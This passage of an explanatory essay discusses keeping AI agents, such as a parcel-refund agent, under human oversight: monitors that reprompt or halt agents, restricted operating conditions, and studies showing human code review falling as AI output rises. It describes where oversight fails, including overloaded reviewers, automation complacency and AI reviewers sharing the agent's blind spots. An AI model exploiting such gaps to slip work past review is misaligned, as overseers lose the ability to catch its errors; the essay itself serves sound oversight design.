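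In tests on simulated household tasks, prompting the agent again at that point reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as it did without the monitor. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but completed fewer tasks. An operator has to choose between them based on how much harm an accident would do. Like any measured failure rate, the estimates depend on past runs, so they can be wrong for a new model or an unfamiliar kitchen.

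### Cases nobody planned for

A company could avoid random variation in its decisions by replacing the agent with a fixed script that grants refunds for parcels marked lost and refuses them for parcels marked delivered. But suppose a flood closes a depot, and the courier marks every parcel there as delivered to clear its system. The script would follow the policy consistently and wrongly refuse a refund to every affected customer.

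People then have to make the adjustments that the script does not. Customers phone to complain, clerks override the script, and a manager changes the rule a day or two later. EUROCONTROL made much the same criticism of machines with little or no variability.

An agent that varied at random would refund some of these customers and refuse others, which would be little improvement. An agent that noticed forty similar complaints from the same town could ask the courier about the depot and tell a clerk what it found. The refund design allows this because the agent may ask questions and pass on what it learns, while a clerk decides whether to make an exception. This gives the agent the most freedom where a wrong attempt would do little harm.

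A designer can also restrict an agent to conditions in which there is good evidence that it works, and have it hand over to a person in all others. Bloomfield and Rushby describe self-driving cars that would operate only on certain kinds of road. An agent restricted in this way must reliably recognise when it has left its permitted conditions, which is easier for a car leaving a motorway than for a refund agent reading an unusual complaint.

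People who take over from an agent or work beside it need to know what to expect from it. Klein, Woods and colleagues argue in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004) that team members can coordinate only if they can predict one another reasonably well, share an understanding of the work, and can redirect each other.

An agent can vary and still be reliable if others can predict what they need to about it. A clerk needs to know that the agent never pays anybody directly and that every refund over $200 will arrive for approval, but not how the agent will phrase an apology. Useful adjustments can be predictable too. A nurse's colleagues will expect her to change her round if they know which patient has got worse, but they couldn't predict a change she made at random.

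### Whether human review can absorb the variation

Many safeguards, including several in the refund design, end with a person checking the doubtful cases. This works only if that person has enough time and attention, but AI agents can produce work much faster than people can check it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed software development at a company before and after a "2x" mandate, presumably an instruction to double output. Developers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before the changes join the main program. Pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times their earlier level, but the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. According to the study, the company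 kept up by letting more changes bypass human review, not by reviewing faster.

The results don't show that quality collapsed. Developers reversed 1.4 times as many changes as before, a smaller increase than in pull requests. That is somewhat reassuring, but a reversal happens only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were looking. Reviewers did still examine AI-written changes. After the mandate, these received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval and merging.

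*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports more mixed results from 224 organisations. Humans typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors caused it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line, whether or not AI had helped to write the change.

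AI may also help reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention, and 89% said they checked whether its comments were valid. These figures are self-reported and don't show how many mistakes the checking caught. AI may also help less than it seems to if the AI reviewer tends to miss the same mistakes as the agent, or if the agent's explanation has already shaped what the reviewer looks for.

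More time wouldn't solve every problem with human review. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. People can also misread correct information. In 1989, the pilots of a British Midland aircraft smelled smoke after an engine failed. On earlier versions of the aircraft, smoke in the cabin would have suggested a fault in the right engine, so the pilots shut that one down. Several instruments showed that the fault was in the left engine. The aircraft crashed, and 47 people died.

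Whether people can compensate for an agent's variation therefore depends greatly on which cases they review. Suppose the refund agent decides 1,000 cases a day and gets 20 wrong, and a clerk has time to check 50 properly. A random 50 will include one mistake on average, and after a few weeks the clerk may stop expecting to find any. Suppose instead that the company sends the clerk the 50 cases on which the agent's drafts disagree most, and these contain 12 of the mistakes. About one case in four is then wrong, which gives the clerk a reason to keep paying attention. The agent may make the same mistake in every draft of the other eight cases, so the clerk should still spend part of the day on unflagged cases.
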